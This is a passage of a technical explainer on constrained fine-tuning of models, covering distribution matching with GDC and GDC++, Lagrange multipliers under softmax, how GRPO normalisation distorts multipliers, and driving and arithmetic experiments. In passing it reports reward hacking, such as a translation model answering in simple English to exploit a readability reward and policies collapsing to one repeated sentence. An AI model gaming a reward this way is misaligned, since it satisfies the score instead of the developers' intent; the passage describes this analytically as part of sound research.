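Dividing by the sum of the weights removes the need to know Z, and the same batch of texts can be used for every value of λ. In a batch of 20,000 biographies, 1,480 of them about women, the estimated proportion about women is 7.4% at λ = 0, 18% at λ = 1, 37% at λ = 2 and 50% at λ ≈ 2.53.

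Khalifa and colleagues stopped the search when the squared distance fell below 0.01. With a single feature, this means a distance below 0.1, so the search could stop with an estimated rate anywhere between 40% and 60%. A search that begins at λ = 0 and moves in small steps will stop near 40%, so some of the shortfall in their results may come from the target distribution itself.

### Stage two: training towards the tilted distribution

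The formula for p applies to complete texts and, as noted earlier, gives no easy rule for choosing the next token. The second stage therefore trains a network π to imitate p, by minimising KL(p ‖ π). The algorithm, called the KL-adaptive distributional policy gradient, draws its texts from a separate proposal distribution q:

1. Start with π and q both equal to the reference model.
2. Sample a text y from q and compute the ratio P(y)/q(y).
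3. Take a gradient step that raises log π(y), with a size proportional to the ratio.
4. After a fixed number of texts (20,480 in these experiments), estimate KL(p ‖ π) and KL(p ‖ q). If π is now closer to p than q is, replace q with a copy of π.
5. Return to step 2.

In the first round, q is the reference model, so the ratio is exp(λ·φ(y)). With λ = 2.53, it is about 12.5 for a biography of a woman and 1 for any other. The round is therefore equivalent to ordinary training on the model's own texts, with each biography of a woman counted about 12.5 times. As q approaches p, the ratio becomes the same for every text, and the procedure becomes ordinary training on samples from p.

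The estimates in step 4 require Z, the average of P(y)/q(y) over texts sampled from q. Khalifa and colleagues estimate Z with a running average, so every text sampled during training contributes.

### What the biography experiments found

| Experiment | Feature | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| 2 | Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| | Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
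| | Business and politics | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| | Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| 3 | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 31.9% |
| | Sports | 100% | 17.5% | 92.9% |
| 4 | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.6% |
| | Art | 100% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 5 | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 37.7% |
| | Business and politics | 100% | 10.1% | 82.4% |
| 6 | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |
| | Science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |

These figures come from Khalifa and colleagues' results table; the text of their paper differs by about a point in places. All the averages moved in the right direction, and in the first experiment training closed about two thirds of the gap to the target. Two averages that had to fall or stay low, sports and business in the second experiment, ended within two points of their targets. All the averages that had to rise ended well short of their targets, except perhaps the sports average that reached 92.9%.

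The second experiment was harder than it looks from each target percentage alone, because the four targets add up to 100%. Unless some biographies count towards two professions, every biography has to match one of the four, and in the original model at least 57% matched none.

In experiments 3 to 6, where the target for one profession was 100%, professions that started out rarer ended with lower rates. Sports rose from 17.5% to 92.9%, and science rose from 1.2% to 74.7%.

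An average over all outputs doesn't show whether the women in the last experiment were scientists. *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2021) reports a new measurement of the trained model, in which 69.0% of the biographies were about scientists, 27.3% were about women and 19.6% were about women scientists. Women therefore made up about 28% of the scientists, compared with about 8% in the original model.

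### Does the tilted distribution have the right proportions?

The second stage can only be as good as the distribution it imitates. Eikema and colleagues checked this for the scientist biographies by sampling from p almost directly, with a method called quasi-rejection sampling:

1. Sample a text y from a proposal q, here the model that GDC had trained.
2. Keep it with probability min(1, P(y)/(B·q(y))), where B is a number the developer chooses. Otherwise discard it and sample again.

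A larger B brings the kept texts closer to p but discards more of the generated texts. When Eikema and colleagues kept one text in ten, 44.8% were about women and 99.7% about scientists. When they kept one in a thousand, the figures were 49.5% and 99.8%, almost exactly the targets of 50% and 100%. The first stage had therefore found good multipliers in this experiment, and the error came from the trained network.

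The first experiment, with women as its only feature, may have been different. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, repeated it with the same stopping rule and estimated KL(p ‖ π_ref) at 0.39 nats. A rate of 50% would require about 0.65 nats and a rate of 40% about 0.41, so their p probably contained closer to 40% women. This is weak evidence, because some divergences in the same table can't be right, such as the zero distance between the untrained model and the science target. But if the search also stopped near 40% in the original experiment, the trained model's 36.7% was only about three points below the distribution it was trained to match.

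A developer can also discard texts instead of training the model. If the proposal is the original model, the ratio P/q is never larger than e^λ, and sampling is exact. To get half women, a developer keeps every biography of a woman and 8% of the others, which uses about seven samples for each text kept. For scientists, half of them women, the base rates that Eikema and colleagues report (1.8% scientists, 0.14% women scientists) imply about 360 samples per text. That is fewer than their thousand, and the sampling is exact. This method is enough for someone who needs a balanced collection of texts once. Training is more useful when the model has to produce balanced text many times, because it avoids the time and computation spent on discarded samples.

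### Why the network falls short

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the policy gradient caused the shortfall by training without it. They sampled a million texts from GPT-2, which took about 48 hours, and kept the 4,600 that contained the word "amazing". These are exact samples from the ideal distribution when every text must contain the word. They held back 500 for validation and trained GPT-2 on the other 4,100 or so in the ordinary way. The model with the lowest validation loss used the word in only 56% of its texts. Further training raised the rate, but the validation loss rose too, a sign that the model was memorising its examples. Memorisation sets in early with so few training texts, so a larger set might have given a higher rate. The experiment still shows that the shortfall is not specific to the policy gradient.

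The loss function is part of the reason. KL(p ‖ π) measures only how much probability π gives to texts that p produces. Suppose 56% of a model's texts contain "amazing", and those texts are distributed exactly as under p. The divergence is then −log 0.56 ≈ 0.58 nats, compared with about 5.4 nats for the original model. That is a reduction of about nine tenths, although 44% of the model's texts still break the requirement.

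The loss is even less sensitive when the rate is in the middle of the range. If p has 50% women and π has 36.7% but otherwise matches p, the divergence is 0.037 nats, down from 0.65 at the start. The remaining 13-point gap accounts for about 6% of the original loss, so other small errors in imitating p can easily contribute more to the loss.

A requirement can also be hard to express token by token. To include "amazing" in every text of limited length, the model has to track whether the word has appeared and fit it in before the end. Khalifa and colleagues mention the extreme case of a requirement that accepts or rejects each sentence according to a hash of its characters. Half of all sentences would pass, but a network would have almost no way to learn which ones.

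### Rare features

Importance sampling can reweight only the texts that were sampled. The word "Wikileaks" appears in about 8 of every 100,000 texts that GPT-2 writes, so a batch of 20,000 contains between one and two on average, and about one batch in five contains none. When a batch contains none, the estimated rate is zero for every λ, so the search has no basis for choosing one.

Having only a few examples is more misleading, because the search then succeeds and returns a precise number. At the base rates above, 20,000 biographies include about 360 scientists, of whom about 28 are women. The multiplier for women depends on this small count, which could easily be 20 or 36 in a given batch. With 20, the search would return a multiplier that actually produces 59% women among the scientists, and with 36, one that produces 43%. The estimate on the original batch would be 50% in both cases,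 but a developer can detect the error by repeating the estimate on fresh samples.

If every text must have the feature, the first stage is unnecessary. The ideal distribution comes from setting P(y) to π_ref(y) for compliant texts and to zero for the rest, then rescaling. The second stage still has to find compliant texts. "Vampire" has a rate of 9 in 100,000, so five out of six batches of 2,048 texts contain no example, and the model learns nothing from them.

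The algorithm updates q because, once π writes the target word more often, sampling from π supplies more examples of it. Khalifa and colleagues compared versions with and without the update on "US", "Paris" and "Vampire", which appear in about one text in 100, 1,000 and 10,000 respectively, with three runs each. Training converged much faster with the update, and the advantage was larger for rarer words. The results were similar whether the test for replacing q used KL divergence or total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability).

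### Matching a distribution or maximising a reward

Khalifa and colleagues compared GDC with three reinforcement learning methods, using 17 requirements that every text had to meet: nine single words, four word lists and four classifier labels, such as "very positive". The first method was REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, which raises the probability of each sampled text in proportion to its reward. Here the reward was 1 for a compliant text. The second was a version of REINFORCE that used P(y) as the reward. The third, from Ziegler and colleagues (2019), maximised the compliance reward minus a KL penalty.

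REINFORCE with compliance as the only reward degenerated into repetition, as described earlier. When the reward was P(y) instead, the model trained to be "very positive" wrote the same sentence, "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!", in all 10,000 samples. This is the cleanest comparison of the two aims, because GDC starts from the same P. The average of P is highest when the model always writes the single most probable compliant text, whereas matching p requires the model to write each compliant text with the probability p assigns to it.

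With the KL penalty, one sentence made up 4,418 of 10,000 samples and another made up 3,560. Khalifa and colleagues saw a similar loss of variety in 5 of the 17 experiments. Measures of repetition within a text don't detect this loss, because each copy is fluent, so the researchers also measured how much the samples overlapped with one another. GDC produced the most varied samples overall, though slightly fewer of them met the requirement than with the KL penalty.

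Korbak and colleagues later ran six experiments of this kind. The table shows three of them, with the share of compliant texts and, in brackets, the drift KL(π ‖ π_ref) in nats. The last column gives the results for an improved version of GDC, described below.

| Every text must | Before | REINFORCE | KL penalty | GDC | GDC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| contain "amazing" | 0% | 100% (78.4) | 82% (5.9) | 65% (5.1) | 69% (4.7) |
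| contain a science word | 6% | 100% (66.7) | 100% (5.9) | 52% (2.9) | 54% (2.1) |
| have positive sentiment | 17% | 100% (80.1) | 98% (6.0) | 59% (1.9) | 60% (1.9) |

GDC drifted least from the original model, but the comparison with the KL penalty is not quite fair. The penalised method ran with a target drift of 6 nats and ended close to it in all six experiments. Restricting the original model to texts with a science word requires a drift of only about 2.8 nats, so some of the lost variety may come from the higher target.

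GDC also changed the model more than necessary. Going from 6% to 54% requires only 0.86 nats if nothing else changes, so more than half of the 2.1 nats came from changes that weren't needed to meet the requirement.

### How different are the two aims?

As derived in the previous section, maximising a reward with a KL penalty also matches a distribution, because it minimises KL(π ‖ p_z), where p_z is the reference model tilted by exp(r/β). Korbak and colleagues prove the same result but still consider distribution matching more general. They argue that a reward scores one text at a time and so can't express a requirement such as that 50% of biographies be about women. They therefore left reward-based methods out of their experiments on rates.

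Their own theorem weakens this claim, because a fixed reward equal to the final multiplier (2.53 for each biography of a woman, with β = 1) gives the same 50%. More generally, any distribution P over the same texts is the optimum of a penalised reward with r = β·log(P/π_ref). The developer still has to find the 2.53, but GDC's first stage does that and works equally well with either training method. The experiments therefore don't show whether GDC's second stage is better at reaching a target rate than ordinary reinforcement learning with the same λ.

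What does differ is the direction of the divergence. Take p to be the distribution in which every text meets some requirement, and consider two flawed models. One writes the compliant texts in the right proportions but breaks the requirement 44% of the time. GDC's loss, KL(p ‖ π), is a modest 0.58 nats for this model, while KL(π ‖ p) is infinite, because the model writes texts that p never does. The other model always complies but produces only half of the variety in p. Now KL(π ‖ p) is log 2, or 0.69 nats, and KL(p ‖ π) is infinite. The results have the same pattern, with varied but incomplete compliance from GDC, and fuller compliance with less variety from the penalised reward. (The penalised method never faces an actual infinity, since p_z leaves some probability for every text.)

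### A baseline for the gradient

Korbak and colleagues also borrowed the idea of a baseline from reinforcement learning to reduce noise in the gradient estimates. If texts are sampled from π itself, the second stage multiplies each gradient by P(y)/π(y). This factor is never negative, so every sampled text's probability is pushed up and only the differences between the pushes are informative, which makes the estimates noisy. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, typically the average reward. The average of P(y)/π(y) under π is always Z, whatever the policy, so Z can serve as the baseline without being estimated again for each new policy. Because this average can't change, GDC is not maximising the ratio as a reward. When the texts come from q, the factor with the baseline subtracted is P(y)/q(y) − Z·π(y)/q(y).

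At the start of the biography experiment, Z is about 1.85. Without the baseline, biographies of women have a factor of 12.5 and all others have a factor of 1. With the baseline, these factors become about 10.7 and −0.85, so training now makes the overrepresented biographies less likely. The baseline doesn't change the expected gradient, but it makes individual estimates vary less.

The improved version, GDC++, came closer to the required rates in seven of ten tasks and drifted less from the original model in all ten. Compliance improved by at most four percentage points, and Korbak and colleagues report no error bars for these gains. Sample efficiency improved more. On the "amazing" task, GDC++ with batches of 256 texts reached 50% compliance after a million samples, while the original GDC with the same batch size never reached it. With batches of 2,048, GDC++ needed four million samples.

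### Prompts, other divergences and present use

A chatbot needs a version of the method that takes prompts. Korbak develops one in his thesis and applies it to translation, summarisation and code generation. Each prompt has its own tilted distribution and its own Z. Without a separate Z, prompts that make the constraint easy to satisfy would produce larger weights and dominate the training.

In 2023, Dongyoung Go, Korbak and colleagues generalised the loss to a family of divergences. They found that the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average, often gave a better balance between compliance and variety than KL(p ‖ π). It is at most log 2, so neither of the two flawed models above would have an infinite loss.

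The experiments with biographies and required words all used GPT-2 and texts of about 40 tokens, so their results, such as the 36.7% rate, are a poor guide to what a current model would reach. The tilted distribution has remained in use more than the algorithm for imitating it. Zhang and colleagues (2025) and Chittepu and colleagues (2026) still use the distribution for models that answer prompts, although their constraints limit an average rather than set exact proportions.

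## Case 2: limiting how often a behaviour occurs

A developer training a model often wants certain behaviours to stay rare while the model learns its task. Ubisoft, a video game company, describes a computer-controlled character that learned to cross a complex map but kept jumping for no reason and swinging its view from side to side. Roy and colleagues, working partly at the company's research lab, developed a method in which the designer states how often the character may jump, for example in at most 10% of time steps, instead of guessing a suitable penalty for jumping.

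### Why the limit reads as a percentage

A CMDP allows any cost function and limits its discounted sum. Designers rarely know what limit to set on such a sum, so some researchers first train an unconstrained agent to find typical values. Roy and colleagues avoid this step by requiring every cost to be an indicator. The discounted sum then equals the probability that the behaviour occurs at a given step (with early steps counting for more) multiplied by the sum of the discount factors, 1 + γ + γ² + …. In a long episode, the discount factors sum to about 10 for γ = 0.9 and about 100 for γ = 0.99. A 1% limit on standing in lava therefore corresponds to a discounted cost of about 0.1 for γ = 0.9 and about 1 for γ = 0.99, and dividing each cost by its sum of discount factors gives 1%. During training, Roy and colleagues simplify further by comparing the limit with the undiscounted average of the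 indicator over recent steps.

The percentage refers to time steps, which may not be what the designer intends. If episodes last 200 steps, a 1% limit permits two steps in lava per episode, but it also permits 20 steps in a row in one episode out of ten. In the language-model experiment below, the percentage refers to whole responses, so a 1% limit on formatting errors permits one bad response in a hundred.

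The average must also reflect the agent's current behaviour. These agents learn with soft actor-critic, which reuses old experience from a memory buffer. The multipliers overshot when the researchers updated them very often using large samples that included steps by earlier versions of the agent. In their smaller test world, they settled on one update every 2,000 steps, using only the steps taken since the previous update.

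### Multipliers that sum to one

If acceptable behaviour takes a long time to discover, a constraint's multiplier keeps rising and can grow so large that it destabilises training. Roy and colleagues therefore pass the multipliers through a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one:

λ_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_0) + exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Here z_0 belongs to the reward and z_1 to z_K belong to the constraints. Training adjusts the z values, which determine the weights λ_k. With three constraints and every z at zero, the reward and each constraint have a weight of 0.25. Raising z_1 to 5 gives the first constraint a weight of 0.98, and raising it to 10 gives it 0.9999. No weight can exceed 1, but a constraint can still dominate the reward because the ratio of their weights, λ_1/λ_0 = exp(z_1 − z_0), has no upper limit. This ratio is the ordinary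 multiplier from the earlier sections.

To test the softmax, the researchers gave an agent an impossible requirement, never to touch the ground. They replaced it with a feasible one after 7.5 million of 10 million steps. With ordinary multipliers, the weight kept growing, the agent's predictions of future rewards and costs diverged, and its performance collapsed. With the softmax, the weights and the prediction errors stayed bounded.

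An impossible requirement still causes problems under a softmax because it takes weight from everything else. When z_1 is 10, the reward and the other two constraints each get a weight of about 0.00005. Girgis and colleagues use the same softmax in Constrained GRPO and warn that a single infeasible constraint can completely stall progress on the others. If one weight is close to 1 but the corresponding rate barely moves, the limit may be unattainable.

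### When the limits crowd out the task

Roy and colleagues set five limits in their main test world. The agent could be off the ground in at most 40% of steps and look away from a marker in at most 10%. It could be in lava in at most 1% of steps, and the same 1% limit applied separately to exceeding a speed limit and to being short of energy. When only one of the five limits applied, the agent learned to reach its goal while staying within it, but when all five applied, it stayed within them and never learned to reach the goal. It had settled on a trivial behaviour that it could hardly change without breaking a limit in the process.

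The researchers fixed this by adding a constraint that the agent reach the goal in at least 99% of episodes. The multiplier on this constraint rises while the agent falls short of the target. Because early successes are too rare for the agent to learn much from them, the researchers also used this multiplier as the weight on the main reward whenever it was larger than that reward's own weight. The main reward includes a small bonus for getting closer to the goal, so the agent can learn from it before its first success. With this change, which they call a bootstrap constraint, the agent reached its goal and met all five limits. The method also worked on a much larger map with four limits, where the success target was 80% and training took up to 50 million steps.

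The grid search described earlier found no fixed weights that worked for three requirements. Automatic weights were not enough on their own either, as the failure with five limits shows. The designer also had to list the task itself as a requirement.

### What GRPO's normalisation does to a multiplier

GRPO scores each response against others to the same prompt, so it does not need a second network to predict rewards. Girgis and colleagues show that this scoring interferes with Lagrange multipliers unless the developer performs the steps in the right order.

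Take one prompt with a group of sampled responses. Let r be the reward, c_k the costs, and σ_0 and σ_k their standard deviations within the group. Let u_0 and u_k be the same quantities after standardisation, for example u_0 = (r − mean of r)/σ_0. The obvious method first combines everything into one signal,

S = λ_0·r − Σ λ_k·c_k

and then standardises S to get the advantage, the score that GRPO uses to make a response more or less probable. Since r minus its mean equals σ_0·u_0, and likewise for the costs, this advantage is

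A = (λ_0·σ_0/σ_S)·u_0 − Σ (λ_k·σ_k/σ_S)·u_k

The effective weight of each term is λ·σ/σ_S rather than λ. Here σ_S is the standard deviation of the combined signal, so it depends on every multiplier. If the terms are uncorrelated, σ_S² = λ_0²·σ_0² + Σ λ_k²·σ_k², so raising one multiplier raises σ_S and reduces the weight of every other term.

Constrained GRPO reverses the order. It standardises the reward and each cost separately and then combines them:

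A = λ_0·u_0 − Σ λ_k·u_k

Each weight is now its λ, with no shared denominator. Softmax multipliers add up to one, so raising one weight still lowers the others, but this is the only link between them.

Suppose the model gives four responses to one prompt, with rewards 1, 1, 0, 0. Cost a is 1, 0, 1, 0 and cost b is 1, 0, 0, 1. The reward and the two costs each have a standard deviation of 0.5, and no two of them are correlated. A second prompt has the same rewards and the same cost b, but no response incurs cost a. This example leaves out the softmax on the multipliers to isolate the effect. The multipliers all start at 1, and then λ_a rises to 4.

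| Weight in the update | Combined first, λ_a = 1 | Combined first, λ_a = 4 | Standardised first, λ_a = 1 | Standardised first, λ_a = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, first prompt | 0.58 | 0.24 | 1 | 1 |
| Cost a, first prompt | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 4 |
| Cost b, first prompt | 0.58 | 0.24 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward, second prompt | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |

When the signals are combined first, quadrupling λ_a raises the weight of cost a by only 63% and more than halves the weights of the reward and cost b. Within one prompt, the shared denominator shrinks all terms by the same factor, so it changes the size of the update but not its direction. The distortion appears when training sums the updates from many prompts. After the increase in λ_a, the reward counts three times as much on the second prompt as on the first, although λ_0 has not changed.

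In an extreme case, all responses in a group earn the same reward and differ only in cost a. S then varies only through λ_a·c_a, so standardising it cancels λ_a, and a multiplier of 0.01 has the same effect as a multiplier of 1.

### Evidence from fixed weights

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) had already analysed this problem for several rewards with fixed weights. It proves that, for uncorrelated rewards, each reward's correlation with the combined advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the total. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Standardising each reward first makes both correlations 0.71.

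The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under ordinary GRPO, the model learned to answer in simple English, which scored 0.99 on the Japanese readability formula in their example. In a similar experiment with Chinese, the share of outputs not in Chinese rose from 14.7% before training to 68.7% with ordinary GRPO. When the researchers standardised each reward first, the share fell to 5.6%.

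Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out that combining rewards before standardising them also discards information. With two pass/fail rewards and two responses, if one response fails both tests, ordinary GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it passes one test or two. Their method standardises each reward within the group, adds the results, and then standardises the sum across the whole batch so that its scale doesn't grow with the number of rewards. When training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools, this raised accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%, averaged over five runs.

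A simpler remedy would be to stop dividing by the standard deviation. This removes the shared denominator, but a reward that varies more still dominates. When Liu and colleagues tried this in the tool-calling experiment, the model never learned the format, whose reward ran from 0 to 1 while the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3. Ichihara and colleagues made the same change and found that 70.7% of the Chinese translations were in the wrong language. Both experiments used fixed weights. Learned multipliers could in principle raise the weight of the neglected term, but Girgis and colleagues do not report testing this.

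Standardising first also has a drawback, because training no longer follows the original Lagrangian exactly, as Girgis and colleagues acknowledge. For an indicator that is 1 with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p·(1 − p)), which is 0.5 at a rate of 50% and about 0.1 at 1%. With large groups, reducing a behaviour's rate by one percentage point therefore counts about five times as much on a prompt where the rate is 1% as on one where it is 50%. The multiplier update still uses the true average, so the limit still applies to the behaviour's actual average rate, but standardising may change how the reduction is spread across prompts.

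A fixed standard deviation can replace each group's own in the division. Ichihara and colleagues also tried a fixed mean and standard deviation for each reward, measured in advance on older translation data, and the model still did not exploit the readability score. They conclude that what matters is a sensible scale. However, the fixed version needs an extra pass over the data and becomes unreliable if the prompts change.

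### A grid world with two 1% limits

Girgis and colleagues first compared the two orders in a simple simulation. An agent on a 10 × 10 grid received a reward only when it reached a goal. A fifth of the tiles were lava, and the agent's battery lost 5% per step unless the agent stood still to recharge. The limits were 1% for stepping on lava and 1% for letting the battery fall below a tenth of full charge.

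Over 512,000 training episodes and five runs, the agents that standardised the signals before combining them let both rates rise towards 1%, which helped them reach the goal. In the agents that combined the signals first, both rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. Their results also varied more between runs. Rates below the limit were allowed, but the extra caution made these agents worse at the task.

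The cancellation described above may explain this. The agent seldom reaches the goal early in training, so many groups contain no difference in reward, and the costs then determine the whole update, however small their multipliers. A sweep over fixed weights is consistent with this explanation. A lava weight of 0.01 was enough to bring visits to lava near their minimum when the signals were combined before standardising, whereas standardising them first gave gradual control as the weight rose.

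### Driving with 99% targets

The second experiment used NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark for planning a car's path over the next four seconds. A scene scores zero if the car has an at-fault collision, leaves the drivable area, drives in the wrong direction or disobeys a traffic light. Otherwise, the score is a weighted average of progress, comfort and similar measures. The first stage has 450 real scenes, and the second has 5,462 synthetic ones in which the car starts from a poor position and has to recover.

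Girgis and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a small model that takes images and text, to imitate human driving. They then applied reinforcement learning on about 11,000 further scenes. In the constrained versions, the weighted average was the reward, and each of the first three conditions had to hold in 99% of scenes. They did not constrain obeying traffic lights because the model already did so almost always.

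The alternatives used the benchmark's product as the reward or added the conditions and the weighted average with fixed weights. These weights were either equal or chosen from the model's known weaknesses, with 0.8 on the drivable area. The researchers also tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that trains a second network to predict rewards, with the product as its reward and with Lagrange multipliers (PPO-Lagrangian). The first three columns of figures are from the first stage.

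| Method | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Progress | Score, stage 1 | Score, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO, product as reward | 0.897 | 0.800 | 0.944 | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| PPO, product as reward | 0.944 | 0.731 | 0.862 | 0.589 | 0.415 |
| GRPO, equal weights, combined first | 0.891 | 0.625 | 0.968 | 0.445 | 0.347 |
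| GRPO, equal weights, standardised first | 0.908 | 0.661 | 0.954 | 0.490 | 0.370 |
| GRPO, chosen weights, combined first | 0.887 | 0.643 | 0.967 | 0.463 | 0.350 |
| GRPO, chosen weights, standardised first | 0.932 | 0.765 | 0.890 | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 0.955 | 0.887 | 0.868 | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constrained GRPO, standardised first | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 | 0.516 |
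| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.721 | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Constrained GRPO with separate standardisation had the best first-stage score but missed its main target. The model stayed in the drivable area in 92.8% of scenes, so it left the area about seven times as often as the 1% limit allowed. Its collision score of 95.7% also fell short of 99%, while its driving direction score almost reached it at 98.9%. Sampling error for the drivable area is only about 1.2 percentage points on 450 scenes, which is too small to explain the gap. The model did meet the limit during training, but the test scenes are deliberately harder.

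PPO-Lagrangian did better on the second stage, with 0.536 against 0.516, and had fewer collisions on both stages, but it made the least progress along the route. It also requires training a second 3-billion-parameter model, which GRPO does not need.

Every method without constraints scored below the original model on both stages. This is most surprising for the product, because those runs trained directly on the benchmark's own score and still lowered it. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the fact that one failed condition makes the whole reward zero. If the car leaves the road in all 16 plans sampled for a scene, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the differences between the plans. Scoring each condition separately still distinguishes a plan that breaks one rule from a plan that breaks three.

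The comparison with fixed weights is less conclusive, because the researchers tried only two sets. They also did not train with the final multipliers as fixed weights, which would have shown how much adjusting them during training contributes. Even so, the table suggests that learned weights mattered more than the order of operations on the first stage. Replacing the chosen fixed weights with learned multipliers raised the score by 0.151 when standardising first and by 0.280 when combining first. Changing the order with learned multipliers added 0.031, which is too small a difference to establish firmly from 450 scenes and one reported figure per method. On the second stage, the same change added 0.080, which is stronger evidence that the order matters.

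The training curves show the fault in the combined version more clearly than the scores do. The multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to 1 and the weight of the reward fell almost to zero, yet the car kept making more progress and never met the target. In any scene where all 16 plans stay on the road, or all leave it, the drivable-area cost does not vary. If the other costs do not vary either, standardisation cancels the tiny weight on the reward. The constraint would have looked infeasible from the multiplier alone. With separate standardisation, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps, and progress fell as the reward's weight fell. When collisions became more frequent after about 2,500 steps, the collision multiplier rose in response.

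### Brevity as the aim, correctness as the constraint

The third experiment used GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. Girgis and colleagues made short responses the objective and correctness a constraint, reversing the usual roles. Without that constraint, training would favour the shortest response whether or not it was correct, so the constraint serves much the same purpose as the success constraint for the game agents. The required rate of correct answers was 75% for the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, 90% for the one with 3 billion and 95% for the one with 7 billion. The smaller models had lower targets because they might be unable to meet higher ones. Correct formatting and whole-number answers each had a target of 99%.

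| Model and correctness target | Method | Tokens | Correct format | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, 75% | PPO-Lagrangian | 347 | 88.6% | 60.4% |
| | GDPO | 297 | 95.3% | 62.9% |
| | Constrained, combined first | 247 | 93.4% | 64.0% |
| | Constrained, standardised first | 293 | 95.3% | 71.2% |
| 3B, 90% | PPO-Lagrangian | 753 | 75.9% | 64.2% |
| | GDPO | 330 | 91.1% | 77.0% |
| | Constrained, combined first | 335 | 96.5% | 75.1% |
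| | Constrained, standardised first | 350 | 98.7% | 80.2% |
| 7B, 95% | PPO-Lagrangian | 328 | 98.0% | 89.1% |
| | GDPO | 127 | 99.0% | 76.8% |
| | Constrained, combined first | 120 | 98.8% | 73.1% |
| | Constrained, standardised first | 257 | 98.9% | 88.7% |

Standardising first gave more correct answers than combining first at every model size, and the difference was largest on the 7B model, at 15.6 percentage points. On that model, PPO-Lagrangian was slightly more accurate than standardising first (89.1% against 88.7%), but its responses were 28% longer. It was clearly worse on the two smaller models.

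None of the models reached its correctness target on the test problems. With separate standardisation, the shortfall was about 4 points for the 1.5B model, 10 for the 3B model and 6 for the 7B model. Girgis and colleagues state that all the targets held on the training problems and describe the difference as a small shift. It is not small for the 3B model, which was supposed to be right nine times in ten and is right eight times in ten. The multiplier responds only to the rate in training, so it stops rising too early once a model has partly fitted its training problems. Estimating the rate on problems kept out of policy training would address this.

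The comparison with GDPO needs care because the two methods have different aims. GDPO combines its rewards with fixed weights, and no choice of weights is equivalent to requiring 95% correct answers. On the 7B model, GDPO's responses were half as long as Constrained GRPO's but 12 points less accurate, a trade-off some developers might prefer. On the 1.5B model, the responses were about equally long and Constrained GRPO was 8 points more accurate, so its advantage is clearer there.

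### Equal influence is not a target

MO-GRPO and GDPO make the terms comparable, but the developer must still find weights that produce an acceptable rate. Ichihara and colleagues give each standardised reward the same weight, and note that this suits objectives of equal importance better than a conflict such as safety against style. When they paired a quality score that favours long answers with a reward for matching a reference length, MO-GRPO barely changed either score. They regard this as the right outcome for two conflicting goals, but a developer willing to accept a slightly worse match to the reference length in exchange for better answers would have gained little.

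Unequal weights can also have little effect. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong responses by at most 1.3 percentage points on problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition. The share rose clearly only at 0.25. They explain that the length reward is much easier to earn, so training improves it first almost regardless of its weight.

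Their solution is to give the length reward only when the answer is also correct. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of overlong responses from 0.2% to 12.3%. Like the driving score, this reward multiplies one condition by another, but correctness is also rewarded separately, so a correct answer that is too long still receives some reward. The effect of the weights also became more predictable, with a lower length weight now steadily producing more overlong responses.

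A fixed penalty can be enough when a behaviour should almost never occur and avoiding it barely reduces the other rewards. Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty to the Chinese readability reward for any output in another language. Under ordinary GRPO, this reduced the share of such outputs from 68.7% to 1.2%. Standardising each reward first lowered it only slightly further, to 0.6%.

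## Case 3: maximising helpfulness above a minimum safety score

Software can count jumps or check formatting, but no simple rule can tell whether a response is harmful, so developers who want to limit harm often train a second model to score it. Limiting harm conflicts with helpfulness when a user asks for criminal advice, because a full answer serves that user better than a refusal. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) treat this conflict as a constrained problem in which training maximises average helpfulness while keeping average harm under a limit. They describe their method as the first to combine constrained reinforcement learning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

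### A harm score with a meaningful zero

In ordinary RLHF, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer response y₁ to y₂ for prompt x with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well. Such a shift doesn't matter when training only maximises the score, but a limit such as "average cost at most 0" is meaningless if the zero point is arbitrary.

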